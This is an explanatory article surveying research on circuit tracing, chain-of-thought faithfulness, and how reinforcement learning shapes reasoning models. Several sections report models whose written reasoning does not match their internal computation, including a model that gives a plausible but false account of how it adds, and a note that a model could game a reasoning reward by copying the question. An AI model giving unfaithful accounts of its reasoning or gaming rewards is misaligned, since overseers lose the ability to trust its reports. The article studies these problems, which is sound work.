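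This work also shows why depth still matters when a model writes out its steps. To choose the first step, the model has to trace the dependencies back from the question before it has written anything it can build on. A model with 16 narrow layers solved longer problems than one with 4 wide layers and twice as many parameters. But the evidence about planning is weaker than the evidence about Dallas, because a probe shows that information is present in the model, not that the model uses it. Ye and colleagues linked the probes' readings to errors but did not change the plan to see whether the solution would change.

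### When features form during pretraining

Researchers have explained the formation of induction heads best in simplified models. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that in their setting, training moves the parameters only within a 19-dimensional space. In experiments, three of those dimensions accounted for the appearance of an induction head. The time until the head appeared grew with the square of the text's length.

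Natural text is harder to analyse. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found a simple equation that uses the length of the texts and the number of texts in each training update to predict when induction heads form. Their formation also depends on how often pairs of tokens repeat and how reliably one token predicts the other. But forming these heads earlier does not always lead to a lower final loss.

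Other studies compare features across saved versions of the same model. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025) found that most features begin to form around one point in training, after a phase in which the model mainly learns simple statistics of text. More complex features appear later. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) followed a one-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that features for particular words gave way to features for grammatical categories, such as nouns formed from verbs. This continued after the model's accuracy had stopped rising.

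The output layer, which turns the final vector into token probabilities, changes early in training. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) found that its main directions in Pythia moved most between steps 128 and 512. At about two million tokens a step, the model had trained on less than 1.1 billion of its 300 billion tokens by then. Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025), in *The Birth of Knowledge*, report that features for particular subjects appear at clear thresholds in both training time and model size. These studies describe when individual features appear, which is only a first step towards explaining how training connects them into a circuit that adds numbers or chains facts.

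### How much the tracing misses

Lindsey and colleagues say that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published successful cases, which may have simpler mechanisms than the rest. Even in these cases, they found only a small part of what the model was doing.

The replacement models are also imperfect copies. Ameisen and colleagues' best replacement for a small 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original 50% of the time, on prompts where the original's answer was right but not too confident. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features left a reconstruction error of 21.7%. In a representative graph from the smaller model, features accounted for 61% of the influence when the researchers counted only paths that ran unbroken from the prompt to the answer, and 80% when they included partial explanations. When they made the same change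 in the original and in its error-corrected replacement, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged more with each further layer.

Because the graphs take the attention patterns as given, they don't explain why a model attends to a particular earlier token. When the text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later "Aunt" again, a graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led the model to predict "Sally", but not how the model found that earlier token. The method misses the main part of the induction circuit. In July 2025 Anthropic published an extension, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, that adds this information to the graphs. The graphs also leave out inactive features by default, so they don't show when the model suppresses a feature, as it does when it recognises a familiar name.

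Each graph covers one token of one answer, which makes reasoning models especially difficult to study. When the method works, a researcher can usually understand a graph in one or two hours. At that rate, a chain of thought with 10,000 tokens would take one person at least five years of full-time work. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) reduces the work by tracing only selected tokens and combining the results into a graph for each sentence. *ADAG* (2026) automates the grouping and labelling that Lindsey and colleagues did by hand. In September 2026, however, *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* still described circuit tracing as labour-intensive and limited to individual examples.

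*ADAG* also works without a replacement model, by tracing the original neurons. Ameisen and colleagues had found neurons clearly worse than features for this purpose, but *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a fairly small number of neurons can be enough. *ADAG* uses the tracing method from that paper. Tracing the original neurons removes the risk that a replacement model uses a different mechanism. However, the calculation treats the model's non-linear parts as fixed, so researchers still have to test the results by changing the model.

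### How far each circuit explains the ability

The three circuits answer different parts of the four questions that the line-breaking example raised.

| Question | Induction heads | Dallas to Austin | 36 + 59 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When does it appear? | Early in training, at a partly predictable point | Unknown | Unknown |
| What is the computation? | Nearly complete in small attention-only models | The main steps for one prompt and a few variations | Two routes, with the same features active across many sums |
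| Why does training find it? | Proofs for simplified models | Unknown | A reason for the addition table, but not for the two routes |
| Does it hold in the largest models? | Correlational evidence | Unknown | Unknown |

Researchers know most about induction heads partly because the behaviour is simple. They can test it on random tokens, and it appears even in two-layer models, which take little compute to train many times. Recalling a state's capital requires facts about the world, so it is harder to study in such small models. Addition falls between these two cases. Ameisen and colleagues could check features on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and they found a similar structure in their 18-layer model.

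Other groups can now look for the same circuits in other models. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the tracing method for open models, including versions of Gemma, Llama and Qwen with one to four billion parameters. These versions are far smaller than the strongest models of 2026.

Tracing addition in versions of an open model saved during training would also show whether its two routes, one for estimating the answer and one for finding its last digit, form together. If the estimate route forms first, the model should for a time give answers that are about the right size but often end in the wrong digit. If the last-digit route forms first, many of the model's wrong answers should be off by a multiple of ten.

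## Whether the written steps produce the answer

Researchers can also study a chain of thought without tracing circuits, by changing the text and checking whether the answer changes too. Writing out steps tripled PaLM's score on word problems, but in later experiments researchers replaced or deleted many of a model's steps and its answers hardly got worse. Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute, summarised the evidence for Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* in July 2026, saying that reasoning models do get better results, but that the text they write isn't necessarily faithful to what happens inside them and a lot of it isn't even useful.

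All of this can be true if the text helps for some reason other than its content, for instance because the extra tokens add computation.

### Dots in place of steps

Researchers can test this by replacing the steps with meaningless text, such as rows of dots. Dots did not help LaMDA in 2022, or GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 later. But Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* that a transformer can learn to use them. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list contains three items whose digits add up to zero in every position, ignoring carries. The list 01, 10, 73, 27 contains 10, 73 and 27, which qualify because 1 + 7 + 2 and 0 + 3 + 7 both end in 0. On lists of 12 items, the model was always right when a row of dots came before the answer, while models trained without dots were right 66% of the time, which is close to guessing.

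At each dot, the model can add one pair of items in a lower layer and look for a matching third item in a higher one, and it can process all the pairs at once. Unlike a written step, however, a dot carries no result back to the first layer. Dots therefore allow more calculations in parallel but not more in sequence, so they should not help a model follow a long series of cup swaps.

The model needed special training to use the dots. Half of its ten million training examples contained written steps instead of dots. These steps listed the sums of pairs in a fixed order, so no step depended on another. A model trained only with dots did no better than one without them. In eight of nine runs, written steps that built on earlier steps also failed to teach the skill. People usually write reasoning of that kind, so ordinary text seemed unlikely to teach models to use dots.

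Some large models have learned to use dots without being specially trained to. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) tested two such open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, by putting dots, a counting sequence or the alphabet between the question and the answer.

| Task | Model | Immediate answer | With filler |
|---|---|---|---|
| A remembered fact plus a given number | DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 72% |
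| The sum of two remembered facts | Kimi K2 | 27% | 36% |
| A short chain of equations | DeepSeek V3 | 31% | 61% |
| A short chain of equations | Kimi K2 | 18% | 36% |

The filler had to come after the question, and scrambled sequences helped less. Not every large model benefited. Qwen 3, with 480 billion parameters, improved slightly on a task about letters but not on addition.

Brauer and colleagues could read intermediate values from the model's vectors at the positions of the dots. When a question asked for the sum of two atomic numbers, the first number appeared at the first few dots, the second at later ones, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model got the sum wrong, both numbers were still present but the sum was missing. They also copied the stored vectors for the dots from one chain of equations into another. This changed the answer in about 35% of cases,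 but produced the other problem's answer in only 6%.

When the model wrote out its steps, each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. With dots, the values formed across the layers in the same order as in an immediate answer, but were spread over more positions. The dots seem to extend what a model can do in one pass, so their success doesn't show that the words in an ordinary chain of thought are also filler.

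### Steps from a different problem

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Some models were trained only on solutions. Others were also trained on logs from A*, a standard search algorithm, which list the squares it considers and the order in which it finishes with them. For a third group, the researchers made the steps misleading by pairing real logs with the wrong mazes.

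| Training data | Mazes like those in training | Mazes with open, cave-like spaces |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Solutions with correct logs | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Solutions with logs from other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |

The misplaced logs contained no information about the maze in the question, so they can't have helped by carrying intermediate results forward. The model may have used the extra positions as larger models use dots. *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), a position paper from the same group, suggests that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than meaning. This fits what Valmeekam and colleagues found when they varied the share of logs they moved: accuracy first fell, then recovered as the share approached 100%.

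They also checked the models' logs. The model trained on correct logs wrote a fully valid one for 97.7% of the familiar mazes it solved, and a model trained on a different kind of maze did so for 81%. They take anything below 100% as a sign that correct answers don't depend on valid steps. This is a strict standard, because a single error invalidates a log of thousands of tokens, and a person can find the right path despite one slip in their notes. Stronger evidence came from reinforcement learning, which raised the second model's accuracy from 56% to 89% while the share of its correct answers with a valid log fell from 81% to 43%.

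These experiments show that a model can learn to benefit from meaningless steps, but not that a model trained on meaningful steps ignores them, because the two models may have learned to solve mazes in different ways. The researchers report largely consistent results after fine-tuning Qwen3 8B, a pretrained model, but it also had to learn from the misplaced logs first.

### Changing one step at a time

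To find out which steps a reasoning model uses in its own chains, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, made small changes to the numbers in a step, had the model answer immediately, and measured how much the probability of its original answer changed. A step may seem unimportant only because earlier steps contain the same information, so they repeated the test with the numbers in the earlier steps altered as well. A step's score is the average size of the two changes. These figures are invented:

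| Earlier steps | Probability of the answer, step intact | Probability of the answer, step altered | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Altered | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

This step scores 0.205. The model could do without it when the earlier steps were right, but relied on it when they were wrong.

Zhao and colleagues treat steps that score 0.005 or less as decorative. On MATH, a set of competition problems, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative, compared with about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. They then deleted steps from Nemotron's chains and asked the model to answer again. It did almost as well without the lowest-scoring half, but its accuracy fell quickly when they deleted the highest-scoring steps, so its answers did depend on part of the text.

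The score probably understates the importance of early steps. A step that chooses a method may have no effect on an immediate answer but determine everything the model writes next. Deleting steps from a finished chain has a similar weakness, because the remaining steps may contain results that the model reached using the deleted ones. The researchers partly addressed this objection by fine-tuning a smaller Nemotron model on 300 shortened chains. The average length of its own chains on MATH fell from 732 to 488 tokens while its accuracy stayed at 88%, so it could evidently write a useful chain without many of its usual steps.

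*Robust Answers, Fragile Logic* (2025) reports the opposite mismatch. In its tests, small disturbances affected the written reasoning more than the answer.

### When the reward depends only on the answer

A reward for correct final answers doesn't depend on the content of the chain of thought. Pavel Izmailov, a researcher at New York University and Anthropic, told Quanta Magazine that training with this kind of reward is unlikely to encourage faithful chains. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues used two measures to test the effect of such training in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026).

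They call the first one Causal Importance of Reasoning, or CIR. They cut off a chain of T tokens after k tokens, make the model answer, and record p(k), the probability of the answer it gives after the full chain:

CIR = (1/T) × Σ JS(p(k), p(T))

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the difference between two probabilities and is zero when they are equal. If the model has settled on its answer before it writes anything, CIR is close to zero. The other measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), shows whether a reader could work out the answer from the chain. The researchers delete the answer from the chain and give the rest to a second model, once with the question and once without. SR is the share of cases in which the second model gives the same answer both times.

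They trained Qwen2.5-3B with reinforcement learning on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. CIR fell on 19 of them and SR on 17. They also trained models to answer the same tasks directly, without writing out steps. On tasks where CIR and SR both ended up low, the direct models scored about five points higher on average. On the other tasks, the models that wrote out steps scored 18 points higher. This suggests that so many steps seem useless because a model trained to write a chain of thought does so even when the task doesn't need one.

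Starting with a few examples improved the model's chains a great deal. For eight tasks on which both measures had been near zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model on chains from OpenAI's o3-mini without the final answers, then applied the same reinforcement learning.

| Example chains | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

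Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to between 50% and 63% with the larger sets. Another remedy, adding CIR or SR to the reward, needs no examples. It generally improved both measures and left accuracy about the same. A model could inflate its SR by copying the question into its chain, so the researchers also used a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained. The extra reward did not reliably help on tasks where the model initially got almost no answers right.

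### A test of whether models apply an algorithm

A model may use its written steps without following a reliable method. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested for such a method with puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. A short procedure solves the puzzle for any number of disks, taking 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n disks. A model that applies this procedure reliably should be able to solve the puzzle with more disks, as long as it has room to write.

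The other puzzles were swapping two rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and taking pairs of people across a river with restrictions on who could be left together. The researchers tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, a smaller version of R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and checked every move with a program. Every model's accuracy fell to near zero beyond some size, and on the Tower of Hanoi this decline began at seven or eight disks. The models wrote longer chains as the puzzles grew, until they neared the size where they began to fail. They then wrote less, although most were far from their token limit. Giving the models the algorithm did not help.

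As with the digits of a long sum, accuracy can collapse even if the chance of an error on each move stays the same:

| Disks | Moves | All correct, if each move is 99% reliable | All correct, if each move is 99.9% reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% |

The sharp fall therefore doesn't show by itself that a model lacks the algorithm. But some details are harder to explain as random slips. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks, but went wrong before move 50 with twelve. It nearly always solved the five-disk puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen fewer examples of the river puzzle because it is rarer on the web.

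Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment written largely by Claude Opus, blamed the models' failures on the design of the tests. At about ten tokens a move, writing out the Tower of Hanoi solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000 tokens, which exceeds the limit of 64,000, and some models wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. The river puzzle has no solution when there are six or more pairs and the boat holds three, yet the models scored zero for not solving it. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, they almost always wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran few trials.

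Apple's researchers then removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the river crossings with six or more pairs. The main result held because the models started failing at smaller sizes. With eight disks, the first error came at around move 40 of 255, far from any token limit, and Lawsen accepts that the models failed before they ran out of tokens. The program test shows that the models knew the algorithm, but in Apple's test they could not carry it out reliably in text.

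Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, looked more closely at these errors in newer models, including GPT-5.2 at a low effort setting. They gave the models the method and asked for one move at a time, each in a fresh prompt. On the Tower of Hanoi, errors were rare and fairly evenly spread. On the checkers puzzle, the models got most moves right almost every time, but got a few wrong more than half the time. Voting among repeated answers often failed on those moves because the model kept making the same mistake. Different models struggled with different moves. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 look eight moves ahead on difficult moves and compared overlapping forecasts, it solved the puzzle with 17 checkers of each colour, which takes 323 moves, in 80% of runs. It never solved the puzzle at that size when asked for one move at a time.

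In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, reported sharp drops in performance on nine puzzles by models including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. They argue that a model with a real algorithm would get worse gradually. The drops are weak evidence that the models lack one, since the paper's own formula for the Tower of Hanoi predicts a sharp drop from constant small errors, as in the table above.

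Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that Apple's results were wrong and came from a training quirk in models now obsolete. He said models from GPT-5.5 onwards "do not suffer from this issue". Both 2026 studies used models older than GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether he is right about the newer ones. Bubeck cited no test results in the article but said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments.

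### Why harder problems take longer

In Apple's tests, chains got longer as problems got harder, then got shorter as difficulty increased further. *Fractal basins trap latent reasoning* (Lai, Bao and colleagues, 2026) offers a physical explanation for the lengthening. The researchers studied small models that write no text but apply the same layers repeatedly to an internal state until it stops changing, then convert that state into an answer. They gave four such models Sudoku, mazes, arithmetic puzzles and visual puzzles, and varied the starting state.

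On easy problems, nearby starting states took about the same number of rounds, but on hard ones a tiny change in the starting state could multiply the number of rounds many times. A map of fast and slow starting states was a fractal, with similarly intricate patterns at every magnification. Slow runs spent a long time near saddle points, states that attract the model from some directions and repel it in others. When the researchers converted these states into answers, they found solutions that were almost right, such as a Sudoku grid with a repeated digit or a path into a dead end.

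The closer a run passes to a saddle point, the longer it is delayed. Suppose the distance from the saddle point grows by 10% each round. A run that passes at a distance of 0.001 then needs 73 rounds to reach a distance of 1, and one that passes at 0.000001 needs 145. Harder problems cause more of these delays because they have more almost-correct solutions.

Lai and colleagues also observed the saddle points forming during training. They trained a model on systems of eight equations with eight unknowns, where each unknown is 0, 1 or 2. At first, the model's internal state got stuck at a nearby wrong solution. After about 150,000 training steps, it abruptly stopped getting stuck and the model began to find the right solution, often after passing close to wrong ones. Learning to escape wrong solutions therefore made the model accurate but also slow on hard problems.

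They present this as a general property of reasoning models, but a chatbot's chain of thought consists of separate tokens, many of them chosen at random, and the model can stop at any time. The length of these texts also doesn't always follow difficulty. Valmeekam and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.98 between maze difficulty and the length of their model's logs on the kind of maze it had trained on, but 0.02 on another kind. Delays near wrong answers also can't explain why the models in Apple's study produced shorter texts on the hardest puzzles, unless something else made them stop early.

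### Which account fits which experiments

Many researchers regard the text as working memory, where the model stores results for later steps. Theorems about added steps show why a model might need such memory. Two experiments support this view directly. Deleting the high-scoring steps lowered Nemotron's accuracy, and on some of Yu's tasks the models that wrote out steps did much better. Working memory doesn't have to contain the whole calculation, so unused sentences in a chain are compatible with this view. But this view can't explain how logs from the wrong maze helped.

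Kambhampati's working hypothesis is that a reasoning model performs "approximate retrieval", a process between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to the former. On this view, the chain adds text to the prompt that makes a useful continuation more likely, and the exact words hardly matter. The hypothesis fits well with the misplaced logs and with the models' failure on a short but rare puzzle. It fits less well with the steps that did affect the answer in Zhao's tests. It is also hard to refute, because almost any new solution could be a combination of retrieved pieces. One test would be to compare a familiar puzzle with an invented one that has unfamiliar rules but needs the same number and kind of steps. If the hypothesis is right, a model will fail much sooner on the invented puzzle.

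Bubeck holds that the model reasons as a person would. The best evidence for this view is what such models achieve. In May 2026, one from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics. Bubeck says that anyone can read its chain of thought, but Quanta Magazine notes that OpenAI published a summary, which two experts had rewritten with the help of another model. A correct proof shows that the model can reach a new result, but not that it did so by the published steps. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a plausible explanation of how it adds 36 and 59, but it had used a different method.

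OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic don't publish their models' raw chains of thought, so nobody outside the companies can repeat the experiments on them. Every researcher Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted that negative findings, especially those from small open models, may not apply to the newest products. In Zhao's tests, larger models tended to have fewer decorative steps. But a stronger model can also do more in a single pass, so it may need its written steps less on school or competition problems. Anyone with access to the raw chains could give one model problems of increasing difficulty, including some it can't answer without written steps, and measure how much its answers depend on those steps at each level.

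## What reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model

The Chinese company DeepSeek trained one of the first open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, almost entirely by rewarding correct final answers. As Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) describe in *DeepSeek-R1*, the company gave a base model with 671 billion parameters questions in mathematics, coding and logic, without worked solutions. The model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for putting its reasoning and its answer between the required tags. During training, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

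The model's solutions also became much longer, and it began to check its work and try other approaches. It wrote "Wait, wait" partway through one equation, then went back to the beginning. Part of the growth in length came from the researchers doubling the maximum length of an answer late in training. Both length and accuracy jumped at that point.

Reinforcement learning may not have created the model's habit of checking its work, even though no one had told the model to do this. The pretraining data contained a lot of mathematics and code, and some of its web pages included answers written by OpenAI's models. Guo and colleagues think that the base model could already produce plausible solutions, and that reinforcement learning identified and improved the good ones. Researchers have since argued about whether this kind of training only elicits abilities the base model already has or also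 teaches it new ones.

### How the training loop works

DeepSeek's method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), repeats a short loop. The model writes 16 answers to each of 32 questions, and a program gives each answer a reward, r. The training program then compares each answer with the others to the same question:

advantage = (r − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards in the group

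If the advantage is positive, training makes every token of the answer more likely. If it is negative, training makes them less likely. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the advantages are:

| Correct answers out of 16 | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
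| 16 | 0 | – |

A rare success has a large effect, as does a rare failure on a question the model usually gets right. If all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question. For a problem the model solves in 1% of attempts, a group of 16 contains a correct answer only 15% of the time. At 0.1%, the figure is 1.6%. So training can't get started on problems the model almost never solves.

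Each answer gets a single score, so a pointless remark in a correct solution gets the same boost as the decisive step. The decisive step should appear more often in correct answers than in wrong ones, so training over many groups of answers can favour it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero generated about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 rounds of this training.

Two other parts of the method keep the changes small. A penalty helps keep the model close to an earlier version of itself. Clipping removes any benefit from changing a token's probability by more than a set factor in one update.

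Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, show how close reward training is to ordinary next-token training. Let p be the model's chance of solving a given problem. For a variant called MaxRL, which increases log p, the direction of the update is:

gradient of log p = average of the gradient of log(probability of the answer), over the model's correct answers

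The right-hand side is also the update for supervised fine-tuning on those correct answers, so the model is in effect learning to predict text that it wrote and a checker selected. GRPO weights the questions differently and adds clipping and the penalty, but the model still learns only from its own answers.

The elicitation view is natural because a model can't learn from a solution it never writes. But each update changes what the model is likely to write, so an answer that was very unlikely at the start may be common after a thousand updates, and the model can then build on it.

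### Counting the problems a model can solve at least once

To find out what a base model can already do, researchers let it attempt each problem many times. The usual measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that at least one of k sampled answers solves. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, then on that problem:

pass@1 = 2%

pass@128 = 1 − 0.98^128 ≈ 92%

A model that scores low on single attempts may still solve most of a test if it gets many attempts at each problem. Reinforcement learning can raise the single-attempt score but reduce the number of problems the model solves given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems in 5% of attempts. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them in 80% of attempts and never solves the other four. Its average single-attempt score rises from 5% to 48%, but it can now solve only six problems, while the base model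 would probably solve all ten given enough attempts.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 5% | 48% |
| pass@16 | 56% | 60% |
| pass@128 | 99.9% | 60% |

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found this pattern in real models. They compared Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on mathematics using reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on a single attempt, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at 128 attempts. Tests on code and on problems with images gave similar results.

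On AIME 2024, the base model could solve almost every problem that the model trained with reinforcement learning could solve. The base model also gave the trained model's solutions a high probability, similar to that of its own more typical answers, though Yue and colleagues checked this on only two problems. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones. Distillation, in which a model learns from another model's answers, had a different result: a model that learned from solutions written by the stronger DeepSeek-R1 improved on its base model at every number of attempts.

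A model given many attempts could have guessed some of these answers. An AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had solved. At least one solution was valid for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and five of six AIME problems. Guessing also can't explain the code results, because a program has to pass a series of tests.

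A more basic problem is that pass@256 counts a problem as solved whether the model succeeds once in 256 attempts or 200 times. A single correct answer among 256 is no use to someone who can't check them. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even a program that chose tokens at random would solve every problem given enough attempts. Saying that a base model "can" solve a problem therefore means little unless the number of attempts is given.

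### Improvement from random rewards

If reinforcement learning mostly elicits existing abilities, it might not need very accurate rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested an extreme case in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialised for mathematics, with several kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Its accuracy before this training was 49.4%.

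| The model earned a reward for | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Answers that matched a wrong solution | 24.1 |
| A random half of its answers | 21.4 |
| Putting an answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Random rewards, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Llama and OLMo models, however, mostly gained little from random rewards or got worse.

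Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping is responsible. Random rewards are as likely to raise a token's probability as to lower it. Suppose that clipping stops the change once the probability has moved by 20%. A token with a probability of 90% then stops falling at 72%, but it can't reach its upper limit of 108%. A token with a probability of 1% can reach both limits, 0.8% and 1.2%. Clipping therefore restricts decreases more than increases for tokens that are already very likely, and whatever the model already does most of the time becomes more frequent.

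This model often reasoned in Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of its answers used code this way, and 60.9% of those were right, compared with 28.0% of the others. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers using code to over 90%. But if the two accuracies had stayed the same, using code in every answer would have raised the overall score by only 11.5 points, to 60.9%. Switching to code therefore explains at most about half of the improvement, unless the answers also got better in some other way.

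In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. It completed the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a newer test, released after the Qwen model, both rates were zero. Qwen had evidently seen many of the MATH-500 problems in training, so random rewards may have helped it recall solutions.

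Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to remove this advantage. Correct rewards steadily improved the model on these problems, beyond what its base version could reach, but random rewards gave no reliable gain. They also found that part of the apparent improvement on MATH-500 came from the prompt format. The base model did badly when questions came in a chat format, and reward training mostly restored the score it could already reach without that format.

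Memorised test problems are not the whole explanation either. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) took versions of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 saved at different points in its training and trained them on synthetic problems. Even correct rewards did little for early versions. For versions from later in pretraining, correct rewards worked but random ones remained weak. Once the model had entered midtraining, a stage that uses more carefully selected data, some runs with random rewards also improved greatly.

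In another experiment, two versions of a model learned from the same answers and the same random rewards. One version came from the end of pretraining and the other from 5 billion tokens into midtraining. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained 2.9 points on average and the later one gained 13.7, a difference that must come from the models themselves.

Researchers also trained the model with random rewards on questions replaced by random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never rose above 23%. The model couldn't have learned any mathematics from this training, which probably made it more inclined to answer in a way that suits mathematics.

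These best runs should be treated with some caution, because Mao and colleagues needed the correct answers to pick them out. A single run with random rewards usually gains much less. This may be why Mao and colleagues report large gains on new problems while Wu and colleagues, who looked for reliable improvement, found none. *Exploration vs Exploitation* and other work report more conflicting results, and in October 2026 *Checking the Checkers*, a review of faulty rewards, still called the question open. But the experiments show that a higher score after reward training, especially on an old test, is weak evidence of new ability.

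### Reward training just beyond what the model knows

Researchers can't tell what most base models have already learned, because they don't know exactly what was in the training data. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, avoided this problem by creating all the data themselves. (Xiang Yue, the third author, did not take part in the pass@k study by Yang Yue and colleagues.) The three researchers trained 100-million-parameter models from scratch on synthetic word problems about subjects such as the animals in a zoo, with more arithmetic operations making a problem harder. A program checked every step as well as the answer, so lucky guesses did not count.

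The models were pretrained on 10 billion tokens of problems with 2 to 10 operations. Afterwards, they could solve almost all problems of this size within 128 attempts, some with 11 to 14 operations, and almost none with 15 to 20. The researchers then applied GRPO with 200,000 samples from one of four ranges: 7–10, 9–12, 11–14 or 17–20 operations.

On problems like those in pretraining, reward training raised pass@1 but never pass@128, whichever range of difficulty it used. Yue and colleagues had found the same pattern. On harder problems, reward training on problems with 11 to 14 operations raised pass@128 both for problems of that size and for those with 15 to 20 operations, which neither stage of training had included. The largest gain was 42 points. Reward training on problems that were too easy or too hard did not bring such gains.

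The training loop helps to explain why. The models wrote six answers to each question. If a model solves a problem in 10% of attempts, almost half of these groups of six contain a correct answer it can learn from. If it solves one in 10,000, only about one group in 1,700 does. If it already solves a problem nearly every time, it has little left to improve. Problems just beyond the pretraining range require something new, but some attempts at them still succeed.

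Zhang, Neubig and Yue also tested whether skills transfer to a new setting. Pretraining included problems with up to 20 operations in setting A, but only the simplest problems, with two operations, in setting B. Reward training then used both settings equally, with problems of up to 20 operations. When setting B made up none or 0.1% of the pretraining data, the models did not learn to solve its harder problems. When it made up 1%, they learned to solve even those with 20 operations, and pass@128 rose by up to 60 points.

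The models had learned long calculations in setting A and the basic vocabulary of setting B, and reward training combined the two. Their solutions to the harder problems in setting B often had a different structure from those they had seen in setting A, so they weren't simply copying solutions and changing the names. But they needed to have the basic elements before reward training. Even a 1% share of 10 billion tokens is about 100 million tokens.

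These results reconcile much of the earlier evidence, which came from tasks that pretraining data cover to different degrees. Yue and colleagues tested real models on school and competition mathematics, which pretraining data cover well, so they were likely to find that reinforcement learning improved the use of existing skills. Studies that reported new abilities mostly used tasks that are rare in pretraining data.

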